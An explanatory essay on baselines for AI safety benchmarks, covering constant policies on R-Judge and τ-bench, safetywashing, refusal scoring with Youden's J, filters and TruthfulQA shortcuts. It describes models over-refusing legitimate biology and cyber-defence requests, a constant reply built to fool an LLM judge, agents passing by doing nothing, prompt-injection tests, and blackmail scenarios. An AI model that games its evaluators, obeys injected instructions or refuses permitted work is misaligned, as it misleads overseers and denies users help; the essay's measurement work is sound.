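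HELM publishes its component scores, so anyone can test its ranking by leaving out one test at a time. In the 2025 table, this never reverses the order of any two models. In 2026, leaving out BBQ moves GLM 5.1 from fifth place to last among the seven models with usable scores. In five of the 15 pairs of models in 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, one model scored at least as high as the other on all five tests, so no choice of weights could put the other ahead.

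## Can a model score well without being safe?

Weighting the tests well doesn't help if they reward something other than safety. A program that always gives the same response can pass a safety test if that response happens to satisfy the scoring rule. A model's general ability can also raise or lower its safety score, because it affects scores on most tests, whatever their subject.

### Always answering "unsafe"

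A developer who lets an AI agent use software tools may want another model to check what the agent did. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models can do this. The benchmark has 569 records of agents at work, which people labelled as safe or unsafe. In one unsafe record, a user who is leaving home asks an agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent turns off the security cameras too.

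The main score is F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of a model's "unsafe" labels that are correct. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model labels "unsafe", which is another name for the hit rate. F1 is their harmonic mean:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)**

A program that labels every record "unsafe" catches all the unsafe ones, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, the share of all records that are unsafe. Its score is therefore:

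**F1 of always answering "unsafe" = 2 × π × 1 / (π + 1) = 2π / (1 + π)**

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues calculated this value for a benchmark release in which 301 of 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the score is 1.054 / 1.527, or 0.690. They ran 21 models, all from 2024 and 2025. This policy outranks five of them, which scored between 0.30 and 0.57.

Balanced accuracy does not reward the constant policy of always answering "unsafe". It is the average of recall and specificity (the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe), so the constant policy scores (1 + 0) / 2, or 0.5. The measure is a rescaled version of Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so 0.5 means no skill. The table compares the constant policy with three of the models. The recall values, and the F1 scores of Llama and GPT-4.1-nano, are calculated from the published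 specificity and balanced accuracy.

| | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1.00 | 0.04 | about 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | about 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | about 0.39 | 0.79 | about 0.49 | 0.59 |

Llama-3.1-8B labeled almost everything unsafe, while o3-mini seldom raised a false alarm but missed almost half of the unsafe records. Neither would make a good monitor. Their F1 scores were about the same, so F1 alone cannot show whether a model raises too many false alarms or misses too many unsafe records.

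Yuan and colleagues compared the models with a weak baseline, random guessing, which scores 0.51. A program that answers "unsafe" at random with probability q has a precision of π and a recall of q, so its F1 is 2πq / (π + q). This rises with q, from 0.51 for a coin flip to 0.69 for always answering "unsafe". Four of the 11 models in the original study beat the coin flip, but only GPT-4o, with 0.74, beats always answering "unsafe".

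### Agents that do nothing

An agent that takes no action is also a constant policy. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested one on τ-bench, where agents handle customers' requests for an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should turn them down. τ-bench counted these tasks as passed if the company's database was unchanged at the end. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. An agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

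Zhu and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a benchmark. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means a positive result shows the agent really succeeded. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. On WebArena, which tests whether agents can use websites, the language model that judged the answers accepted an empty reply to questions with no answer.

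τ-bench mainly tests usefulness, but the tasks that an idle agent passes are the ones that call for restraint. Safety tests are especially exposed to this flaw, because the safe response is often to leave something undone. To tell an agent that recognised the problem from one that never looked at it, a test needs some further evidence, such as an explanation to the customer of why the ticket can't be changed.

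Later benchmarks have fixed some of this. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, introduced separate checks of the database, the information the agent gives the user and the actions it takes, but not every task uses every check. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 146 of τ²-Bench's airline and banking tasks and found 23, all airline tasks, on which an agent that does nothing gets full marks. The correct solution to these tasks leaves the database unchanged, and they don't require the agent to take particular actions or include particular information in its messages.

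A model can also beat the idle agent without doing the task correctly. On another 33 tasks, the checks rejected the idle agent but accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong detail. On the average task in this group, they rejected only 53% of such attempts.

Zhang and colleagues found that doing nothing always fails on the 72 tasks they could test from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science. Those tasks are easier to protect because they ask the agent to produce something. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) has a language model check the agent's final message even when a request requires no change to a database, which is the harder case.

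Zhu and colleagues also repaired CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can break into websites. It had counted a command in a database's log as a successful attack, even if the database never executed the command. This flaw and another made the agents look more dangerous than they were, and fixing both reduced the overestimate of their performance by 33 percentage points.

### Constant answers that won contests

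A constant policy can also score well when the judge is a language model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted programs that gave the same irrelevant reply to every instruction. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compared each reply with one from a reference model and picked the better one. The most successful constant reply won 86.5% of these comparisons after a correction for length, while the best verified real model won 57.5%.

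Ordinary constant texts, which praised themselves or claimed to meet every criterion, won less than 1% of the time. Zheng and colleagues designed the winning text to confuse the judge about which replies it was comparing, and refined it without access to the benchmark's instructions. The text also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best real model scored 8.96.

These contests measured general quality using a judge that is now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about today's safety tests. They do show that testing a few harmless constant replies doesn't establish how well a constant policy can score. If a developer could benefit from a high score, someone should also test replies designed to exploit the judge.

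### The safest model depends on the test

Wang and colleagues also asked whether a developer could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four, with the official code and scoring rules, on up to 22 models from nine organisations:

- **R-Judge:** the model labels records of other agents' behaviour.
- **InjecAgent:** the model acts as an agent and reads data that contains hidden malicious instructions. The score is the share of these attacks that fail.
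- **AgentHarm:** the model receives harmful tasks with several steps. The score falls as it completes more of them.
- **AgentDojo:** this also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but only five models have results.

AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge gave very different rankings for the 18 models with results on all three. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm (0.89), the second least safe on InjecAgent (0.32) and the worst at recognising safe records on R-Judge (0.04). GPT-4.1-nano had the highest score on InjecAgent (0.94) but came 13th on AgentHarm (0.42). The benchmarks test different behaviour, so the disagreement does not make any of them wrong, but a developer who picks the safest model on one benchmark may get a model that does poorly on another.

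Across 18 models, Spearman's rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones) between AgentHarm and the recognition of safe records was +0.02. An early group of seven models had given −0.64, which suggested a trade-off in which models that avoid harmful tasks also raise more false alarms. But when Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, so the early result could easily have been chance.

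Some of the scores also reward incompetence. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks safe. On InjecAgent, only 116 of Llama-3.1-8B's 300 outputs were in a usable format. Its score depends heavily on what happens to the rest:

| Unusable outputs count as | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 12% | 70% |
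| Left out | 32% | 71% |
| Safe | 74% | 71% |

If unusable outputs count as safe, Llama moves ahead of Gemini. Models with better scores on knowledge tests also produced more usable outputs, so counting unusable ones as safe can systematically favour weaker models.

### General ability as a baseline

On other safety tests, higher ability raises the score. Schaefli and Gupta asked how much a river model adds to what the seasons already explain, and researchers can ask how much safer a model is than its general ability would predict. They measure the ability of many models, fit a line that predicts the safety score from ability, and subtract the prediction:

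**remainder = safety score − (a + b × ability)**

Here a and b are the intercept and slope of the line. In this invented example, a is 40 and b is 0.5:

| | Ability | Predicted safety score | Actual safety score | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 80 | 80 | 82 | +2 |
| Small model | 40 | 60 | 70 | +10 |

The large model has the higher score, but the small one is further above its baseline.

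Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, showed why such a baseline might be needed. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models. This single number captured 71% of the variation, and they treated it as each model's general ability. Its rank correlations with safety scores, with every score oriented so that higher is safer, ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative:

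| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.81 |

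About half of the benchmarks in the study were closely tied to general ability. A developer could raise scores on these just by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. For comparison, pairs of ability tests had an average correlation of 0.675. This comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because the measure of general ability combines 12 tests, which makes it less noisy than any single test, so it tends to correlate more strongly with everything. The models also ranged from tiny to very large, and correlations could be weaker among models of similar size.

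The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of test. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a model that always states the same confidence, this splits into two parts:

**Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)**

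Only the first part measures calibration. In the invented example below, lower scores are better:

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration part | Accuracy part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated model | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident model | 95% | 90% | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.0925 |

The overconfident model gets the better score because it answers more questions correctly. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone. They prefer scores that separate safety from ability by design, because researchers have often ignored advice to adjust for ability afterwards.

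### What remains after the adjustment

Wang and colleagues tested whether safety scores still predicted three outcomes after adjusting for ability. They measured ability as the average of two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, after putting both on a common scale. They converted all scores to ranks, subtracted the part predicted by ability from both the safety score and the outcome, and correlated the remainders. The outcomes, taken from other tests, were success at customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and refusing harmful requests despite three known jailbreaks.

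| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test is clearly distinguishable from chance, and its 95% interval, calculated by resampling the developers, is wide (0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so their agreement is not evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general.

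The other adjusted correlations could be real but too small for the study to detect, because with 18 models it could reliably find only correlations of about 0.62 or more. Wang and colleagues ran each model once and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call the analysis exploratory. The correlation between ability and avoiding blackmail and leaks also weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when they expanded the group from 21 models to 40.

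MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge, not the ability to plan or use tools. A model that knows a lot but plans or uses tools poorly could therefore keep a high adjusted score on AgentHarm by failing at harmful tasks. To check this, Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with the rate at which models refused its tasks, and the correlation with the jailbreak test only fell from 0.72 to 0.67. The models that did well on AgentHarm also didn't refuse more harmless requests on XSTest. So failed attempts and blanket refusal seem unlikely to explain most of the result, although the XSTest comparison covered only 17 models.

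### When ability is part of safety

A safety score can correlate with ability and still be valid. An agent that turns off the security cameras along with the lights may simply not understand what the cameras are for. A more able agent would make fewer such mistakes, and its users would be safer. A good test of these accidents should therefore correlate with ability. Ren and colleagues accept that if a valid safety test tracks ability, the problem it measures will probably shrink as models improve. They conclude that safety researchers should work on other problems, but this is advice about where to spend effort and does not show that the score is invalid.

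Adjusting scores for ability can also hide real differences in safety. Suppose one agent causes an accident in 30% of risky tasks and a more able one in 10%, and both rates are exactly what the agents' abilities predict. Both agents then have a remainder of 0, even though people who use the second have a third as many accidents. The remainder is useful for judging whether a developer's safety work added anything, but someone choosing an agent needs the accident rates.

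On tests of dangerous knowledge, adjusting for ability can reverse the safety ranking of models. If a new model's ability predicts that it will answer 80% of questions about weapons correctly and it answers 70%, it looks safer than expected. An older model that answers 40%, as predicted, looks average, although it could give an attacker much less useful information.

Another problem is that ability may predict safety without causing it. If the developers with the most able models also do the most safety training, the fitted line will include the effect of that training, and adjusting for ability will remove that effect from the scores. The data from Wang and colleagues suggest that developers do differ in ways that ability cannot explain. Among models with similar knowledge scores, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Comparing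 models of similar ability reports the original scores and needs no fitted line.

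## What should a refusal score be compared with?

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score if all the requests are harmful, so a refusal test also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. If the harmful requests are about bombs and the harmless ones are about cakes, a model can score well just by reacting to the word "bomb". Most of the harmful questions in *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) were made by changing a few words in a harmless one, so that "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) became "kill a person". OR-Bench later expanded the harmless side to 80,000 prompts. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), OR-Bench found across 32 models that safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

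### Three policies that score 0

When a test includes both kinds of request, each model can be plotted as a point, with its false-alarm rate (here called the false-refusal rate) on the horizontal axis and its hit rate on the vertical axis. A perfect model is in the top left corner. Any policy that doesn't depend on the request's content has the same rate on both axes, so it lies on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right.

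| Policy | False-refusal rate | Hit rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always refuse | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The invented model from the first section | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Perfect model | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Youden's J is the hit rate minus the false-refusal rate. When the hit rate is plotted against the false-refusal rate, J is a point's height above the diagonal. A model that refuses 90% of requests at random scores 0, because both of its rates are 0.90. A developer therefore can't raise J by making a model refuse more requests indiscriminately, although that change can raise F1.

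J is a skill score with its baseline built in. It is the skill formula applied to balanced accuracy, with the 0.5 that every policy on the diagonal scores as the baseline:

**skill = (balanced accuracy − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = hit rate + (1 − false-refusal rate) − 1 = J**

A negative J means that the model refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

Meteorologists needed such a score as early as 1884, when John Finley published his tornado forecasts. *Rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) gives his results as 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but never forecasting a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley scores 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.52, on J, and never forecasting a tornado scores 0.

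### Same hit rate, very different models

*RefusalBench* tests requests for help with designing and studying proteins on a computer. Its 141 main prompts form 47 groups of three. Within a group the task stays the same and only the protein changes:

- **Benign:** a human protein with no known biosecurity risk.
- **Borderline:** a protein from a dangerous microbe, such as the one that causes tuberculosis.
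- **Dual-use:** a toxin, or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled microbes.

Another 15 prompts are clearly dangerous. They ask for practical help in making something more harmful and mention no medical or defensive purpose. Weidener and colleagues sent every prompt to each of 19 models five times.

On Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard, which includes some newer models, nine models refuse at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on the benign prompts range from 3% to 91%. The table shows six of the nine, with J calculated once for each set of prompts that could count as harmful.

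| Model | Clearly dangerous refused | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | J (clearly dangerous) | J (dual-use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 32.3% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 76.6% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
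| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of the main prompts, more than any other model, but its J is close to that of a program that refuses everything.

An earlier version of the same model is another useful baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 had a J of 0.67, while Opus 4.7 had a J of 0.23 because it refused 77% of benign prompts, up from 33%. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression rather than a safety improvement. That is true on their test, but Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use and clearly dangerous prompt, so the test could not have shown a safety improvement. The test also left out disguised requests, where a stricter model might do better.

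### Which requests count as harmful?

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a J of 0.92 or 0.13, depending on which prompts count as harmful. The leaderboard uses the clearly dangerous ones, and the paper mainly uses the dual-use ones.

Both choices have a weakness. The dual-use prompts present the work as legitimate research. One asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote. The paper's J counts refusing this prompt as a hit, but a laboratory working on the antidote would call it a false refusal. The clearly dangerous prompts avoid this problem, but they are worded differently from the benign ones, so a model may recognise them by their phrasing alone.

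J also counts partial help as a full answer. Gemini gave incomplete or hedged help on 64% of the dual-use prompts. Weidener and colleagues note that partial help can range from a complete protocol with a disclaimer to a pointer towards harmless information.

J can even be negative when a test hides the danger well. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard, all given to AI agents. In one fictional task, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that it is toxic. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

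These results suggest that the systems reacted mostly to wording. The routine tasks contain many words such as "pathogen", while the experts who wrote the hazardous ones avoided obvious warning signs. In everyday use, where many harmful requests are less carefully disguised, the same systems could have a positive J.

Wintermute and colleagues also provide a human baseline for strictness. They pair each routine task with a published study in which it would have been relevant, so a system that refuses the task is stricter than the journal that published the study. They don't conclude that an ideal system would refuse none of these tasks, since an open consumer chatbot may need stricter rules than a service for verified scientists.

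### Refusals to cyber defenders

Some studies measure only false refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The study counted evasive or deliberately vague replies as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for securing systems against attack, 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 0% for reading activity logs.

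A model that never refused would get a perfect score on this test, so interpreting a low refusal rate requires a second test. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest refusal rate, 6.6%, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4o and 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But in *RefusalBench*, Llama refused only one of 75 attempts at the clearly dangerous prompts. It seldom refuses anything, at least in biology, so its low rate on this test is little evidence that it can tell defenders from attackers.

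The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had permission and 11.6% of those in which they didn't. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote the refused prompts without the statement of permission, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of this fall could be chance, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. The right baseline for the 13.7% is therefore the refusal rate after resending the same refused prompts unchanged.

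### How much of the score comes from the filter?

Many providers run a filter, a separate program that can block a request before it reaches the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 2,680 harmful prompts in four languages. A score of 1 means that the system refused every prompt. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, while the others ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. But the providers' filters had blocked every prompt to the top two models, so those two scores don't measure whether the models themselves would have refused. The test also has no harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked all messages would have scored 1.00 too.

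A system with a filter refuses a request if either the filter or the model does:

**system's rate = filter's rate + (1 − filter's rate) × model's rate on what gets through**

This applies to both the hit rate and the false-refusal rate, as in this invented example:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Model, on what gets through | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
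| Whole system | 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90 | 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145 | 0.755 |

The filter alone reaches a J of 0.70, and adding the model raises the system's J to 0.755. With the filter as the baseline, the model contributes a skill of (0.755 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.18.

The model's own J can't be read from the middle row, because the filter has already removed the requests that are easiest to recognise. Measuring it requires running the model without the filter and comparing the result with a suitable baseline, such as an earlier model tested in the same way. In the study by Wintermute and colleagues, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of attempts at the routine tasks, and the model refused another 4%. The model refused 4 / 60, or about 7%, of the attempts that reached it. Someone who saw only the total of 44% might try to fix the model, even though the filter caused most of the false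 refusals.

The two scores also matter to different people. A customer deals with the whole system, while a company that runs the model on its own computers may not have the filter. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 launched with the same underlying model, but Anthropic removed some safeguards from Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A test of Fable 5 as a product therefore provides little evidence about Mythos 5.

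The share of requests that a filter blocks also depends on who is asking. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the firm Vals AI. Both figures can be right, because most sessions involve neither subject. Fable 5 passed blocked questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Vals AI published one set of scores that included the weaker model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

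### What would a keyword filter score?

A list of forbidden words is the cheapest filter, and it shows how much of a score a system can earn from wording alone. In the first section's example, the filter refused 93% of the harmful requests, and the model's skill against it was only 0.29. Suppose the filter also blocks 120 of the 200 harmless requests, because many of them contain a forbidden word:

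- **Filter's J:** 0.93 − 0.60 = 0.33
- **Model's J:** 0.80, as before
- **Model's skill against the filter:** (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.70

The harmless requests reveal an advantage that the harmful ones did not. On XSTest, a keyword filter should score close to 0, because a filter that blocks "kill" blocks requests about killing a computer program as well as requests about killing a person. On the tasks from Wintermute and colleagues, it would probably score below 0, as most of the real systems did.

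A keyword list may still be too easy to beat. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They measured success as the chance that a refused prompt gets a higher predicted risk of refusal than an answered one, so guessing scores 0.5. Predictions based on alarming words and statements of permission scored 0.57, while predictions based on a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. A small program trained on such summaries would be harder to beat than a keyword list, and it still wouldn't reason about what the user intends.

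### What would the user get without the answer?

J counts every answered harmful request as one miss, but some answers do much more harm than others. An answer that repeats the first page of a web search adds little danger, even if a judge correctly labels it as compliance. An ordinary web search and the same model without safeguards are two baselines that help measure the harm. The first shows what a user could find anyway, and the second shows what the safeguards held back.

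In this invented example, experts rate how far each source would take someone towards a harmful goal, from 0 to 10:

| | Subject A | Subject B |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2 | 6 |
| System with safeguards | 3 | 6 |
| Same model without safeguards | 8 | 6 |

On subject A, the model could have added 6 points to what a web search provides, and the safeguards prevented 5 of them, or 83%. On subject B, the model adds nothing to a web search, so refusing prevents no harm. Counting refusals would not distinguish the two subjects.

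People using web search should have the same amount of time as people using the model, and they should be the same kind of user. Time matters because a model can be dangerous without revealing any secrets if it takes minutes to collect scattered information that a person would need weeks to find. The second baseline, the model without its safeguards, is often harder to obtain because outsiders rarely have access to it. The developer or a trusted tester may have to run that comparison.

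The harm from a false refusal also depends on the available alternatives. A researcher whose blocked question goes to a slightly weaker model loses less than one who gets no answer. The cyber defenders in the study by Campbell and colleagues could rephrase a request or do the work by hand, but an agent working alone might fail.

### One harmful request in 1,000

J gives the hit rate and the false-refusal rate equal weight, however rare harmful requests are. In Finley's forecasts, 72 of the 100 tornado warnings were false alarms, but they lowered J by only 0.03 because there were so many occasions without a tornado. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, notes that J approaches the hit rate when events are rare.

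Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The table compares two invented models with the two constant policies. The last two columns show weighted error totals, counting each false refusal as 1 and each answered harmful request as 100 or 1,000.

| | Hit rate | False-refusal rate | J | Misses | False refusals | Cost (100 to 1) | Cost (1,000 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
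| Strict model | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 10 | 99,900 | 100,900 | 109,900 |
| Lenient model | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 200 | 9,990 | 29,990 | 209,990 |
| Never refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Always refuse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 999,000 | 999,000 | 999,000 |

The strict model has the higher J, but if a miss counts as much as 100 false refusals, its weighted error total is more than three times the lenient model's and slightly higher than that of never refusing at all. About 99% of the requests it refuses are harmless. The strict model prevents 190 more misses than the lenient one but makes 89,910 more false refusals, so the two models break even when a miss counts as much as about 473 false refusals. At 1,000 to 1, the strict model is the better choice.

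Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that choosing the highest J always implies a particular ratio of costs, which changes with how common the condition is. If P is the share of requests that are harmful and R is the cost of a miss in false refusals, then:

**cost per request = P × (1 − hit rate) × R + (1 − P) × false-refusal rate**

If R equals (1 − P) / P, this simplifies to (1 − P) × (1 − J), so the model with the highest J also has the lowest cost. Anyone who ranks models by J therefore accepts this ratio, usually without having chosen it. The ratio is 999 to 1 when 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, and 1 to 1 when half are.

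At 999 to 1, always refusing and never refusing cost the same, which is why both can serve as J's zero point. At any other ratio, one of them is cheaper and makes the harder baseline:

**skill = 1 − model's cost / cost of the cheaper constant policy**

At 100 to 1, this gives the strict model −0.01 and the lenient model 0.70. At 1,000 to 1, it gives 0.89 and 0.79, almost exactly their J values.

The ratio affects only some of the comparisons in *RefusalBench*. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both refused all the dual-use prompts, but Opus 4.6 had fewer false refusals, so it is better on that test at any ratio. Grok 4.20 has a higher J than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it missed 18% of the dual-use prompts, while Sonnet missed none. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful and people used the models as in the test, Sonnet would be the better choice whenever a miss was worse than about 1,600 false refusals.

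A provider could reasonably set the ratio much higher than that for help with a biological weapon, and much lower for help with picking a lock. Anthropic made such a choice for Claude Fable 5.1, whose filters block some harmless cybersecurity requests to leave a wider safety margin. If a provider publishes both rates and an estimate of how common harmful requests are, readers who disagree with its ratio can apply their own.

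## What should an honesty score be compared with?

Researchers use the word "honesty" for three different things. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

- **Saying what is true.** A model that answers "Sydney" fails, whatever the reason. One useful baseline is a rule that picks answers without reading the questions.
- **Saying what one believes.** A model fails if it answers "Canberra" to a plain question but "Sydney" when someone wants to hear that. The baseline is the model's own plain answer.
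- **Admitting what one does not know.** A model that has no idea and guesses fails, even if it happens to guess "Canberra". The baselines are a program that answers everything and one that declines everything.

### Passing a truth test without reading the questions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans) contains 817 questions about popular misconceptions. The best model tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Both the models and the people wrote their own answers. Many researchers later used a multiple-choice version, which is easier to score but has no human baseline of its own.

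The multiple-choice version can be passed without knowing any facts. The researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, examined 256 of its questions and found that two rules were enough for a high score:

1. **Drop any answer that implies another.** Only one option is correct, so an option that would make a second one correct must be wrong. "Jesus turned water into wine" implies "water can be turned into wine", so it cannot be the answer.
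2. **Pick the odd one out.** The wrong options often repeat one misconception in different words, so the correct one tends to stand apart.

For each question, TurnTrout used whichever rule left fewer options and guessed among those. Applied perfectly, this would be right 79.6% of the time, although a labelling mistake makes that figure slightly too high. When a Gemini model applied the rules without seeing the questions, it was right 66.6% of the time. GPT-4 had scored 60% at its release, and the best score that TurnTrout found, as of November 2024, was 80.8%. The skill behind that best score depends heavily on the baseline:

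| Baseline | Baseline's accuracy | Skill of a model with 80.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.4% | 0.75 |
| The two rules, applied by Gemini | 66.6% | 0.43 |
| The two rules, applied perfectly | 79.6% | 0.06 |

The rules show how well a model could do without knowledge, not that any real model used them. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom helped create the original test, introduced a version with only one correct and one incorrect option, which leaves no odd one out. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version, which the researchers took as a sign that models had not been using the extra options as clues.

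That inference is weak because guessing scores 50% on the new version and only about 22% on the old one, so scores should rise anyway. If a model went from 80% to 85%, its skill against guessing would fall from 0.74 to 0.70.

The repaired version also contains clues to which answers are true. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple program that separates true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. It uses only six features of the answer, such as its length, its hedging words and the number of negations, and not the question. Negation is the most useful clue, since 25% of the true answers open with one, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly because the right response to a misconception is often "no".

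*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger question-blind baseline. A small language model trained to choose between the two answers without the question was right 83% of the time on pairs held back from training. Some of that accuracy may come from real knowledge. Anyone can tell without the question that "water cannot be turned into wine" is more likely to be true than "miracles allow water to be turned into wine". The six-feature program has no such knowledge, so it is the better baseline for style alone. A model with 90% accuracy has a skill of 0.80 against guessing, 0.68 against the six features and 0.41 against the trained model.

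Namjoo and colleagues also removed the pairs with the most revealing clues. On the 476 pairs that remain of the original 790, their program is right only 52.2% of the time. The ranking of 14 models barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.915), so these clues probably didn't determine which models scored highest. But removing one set of clues from a test can leave others. Chandak and colleagues' model, which answers without seeing the question, scored 87% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of it.

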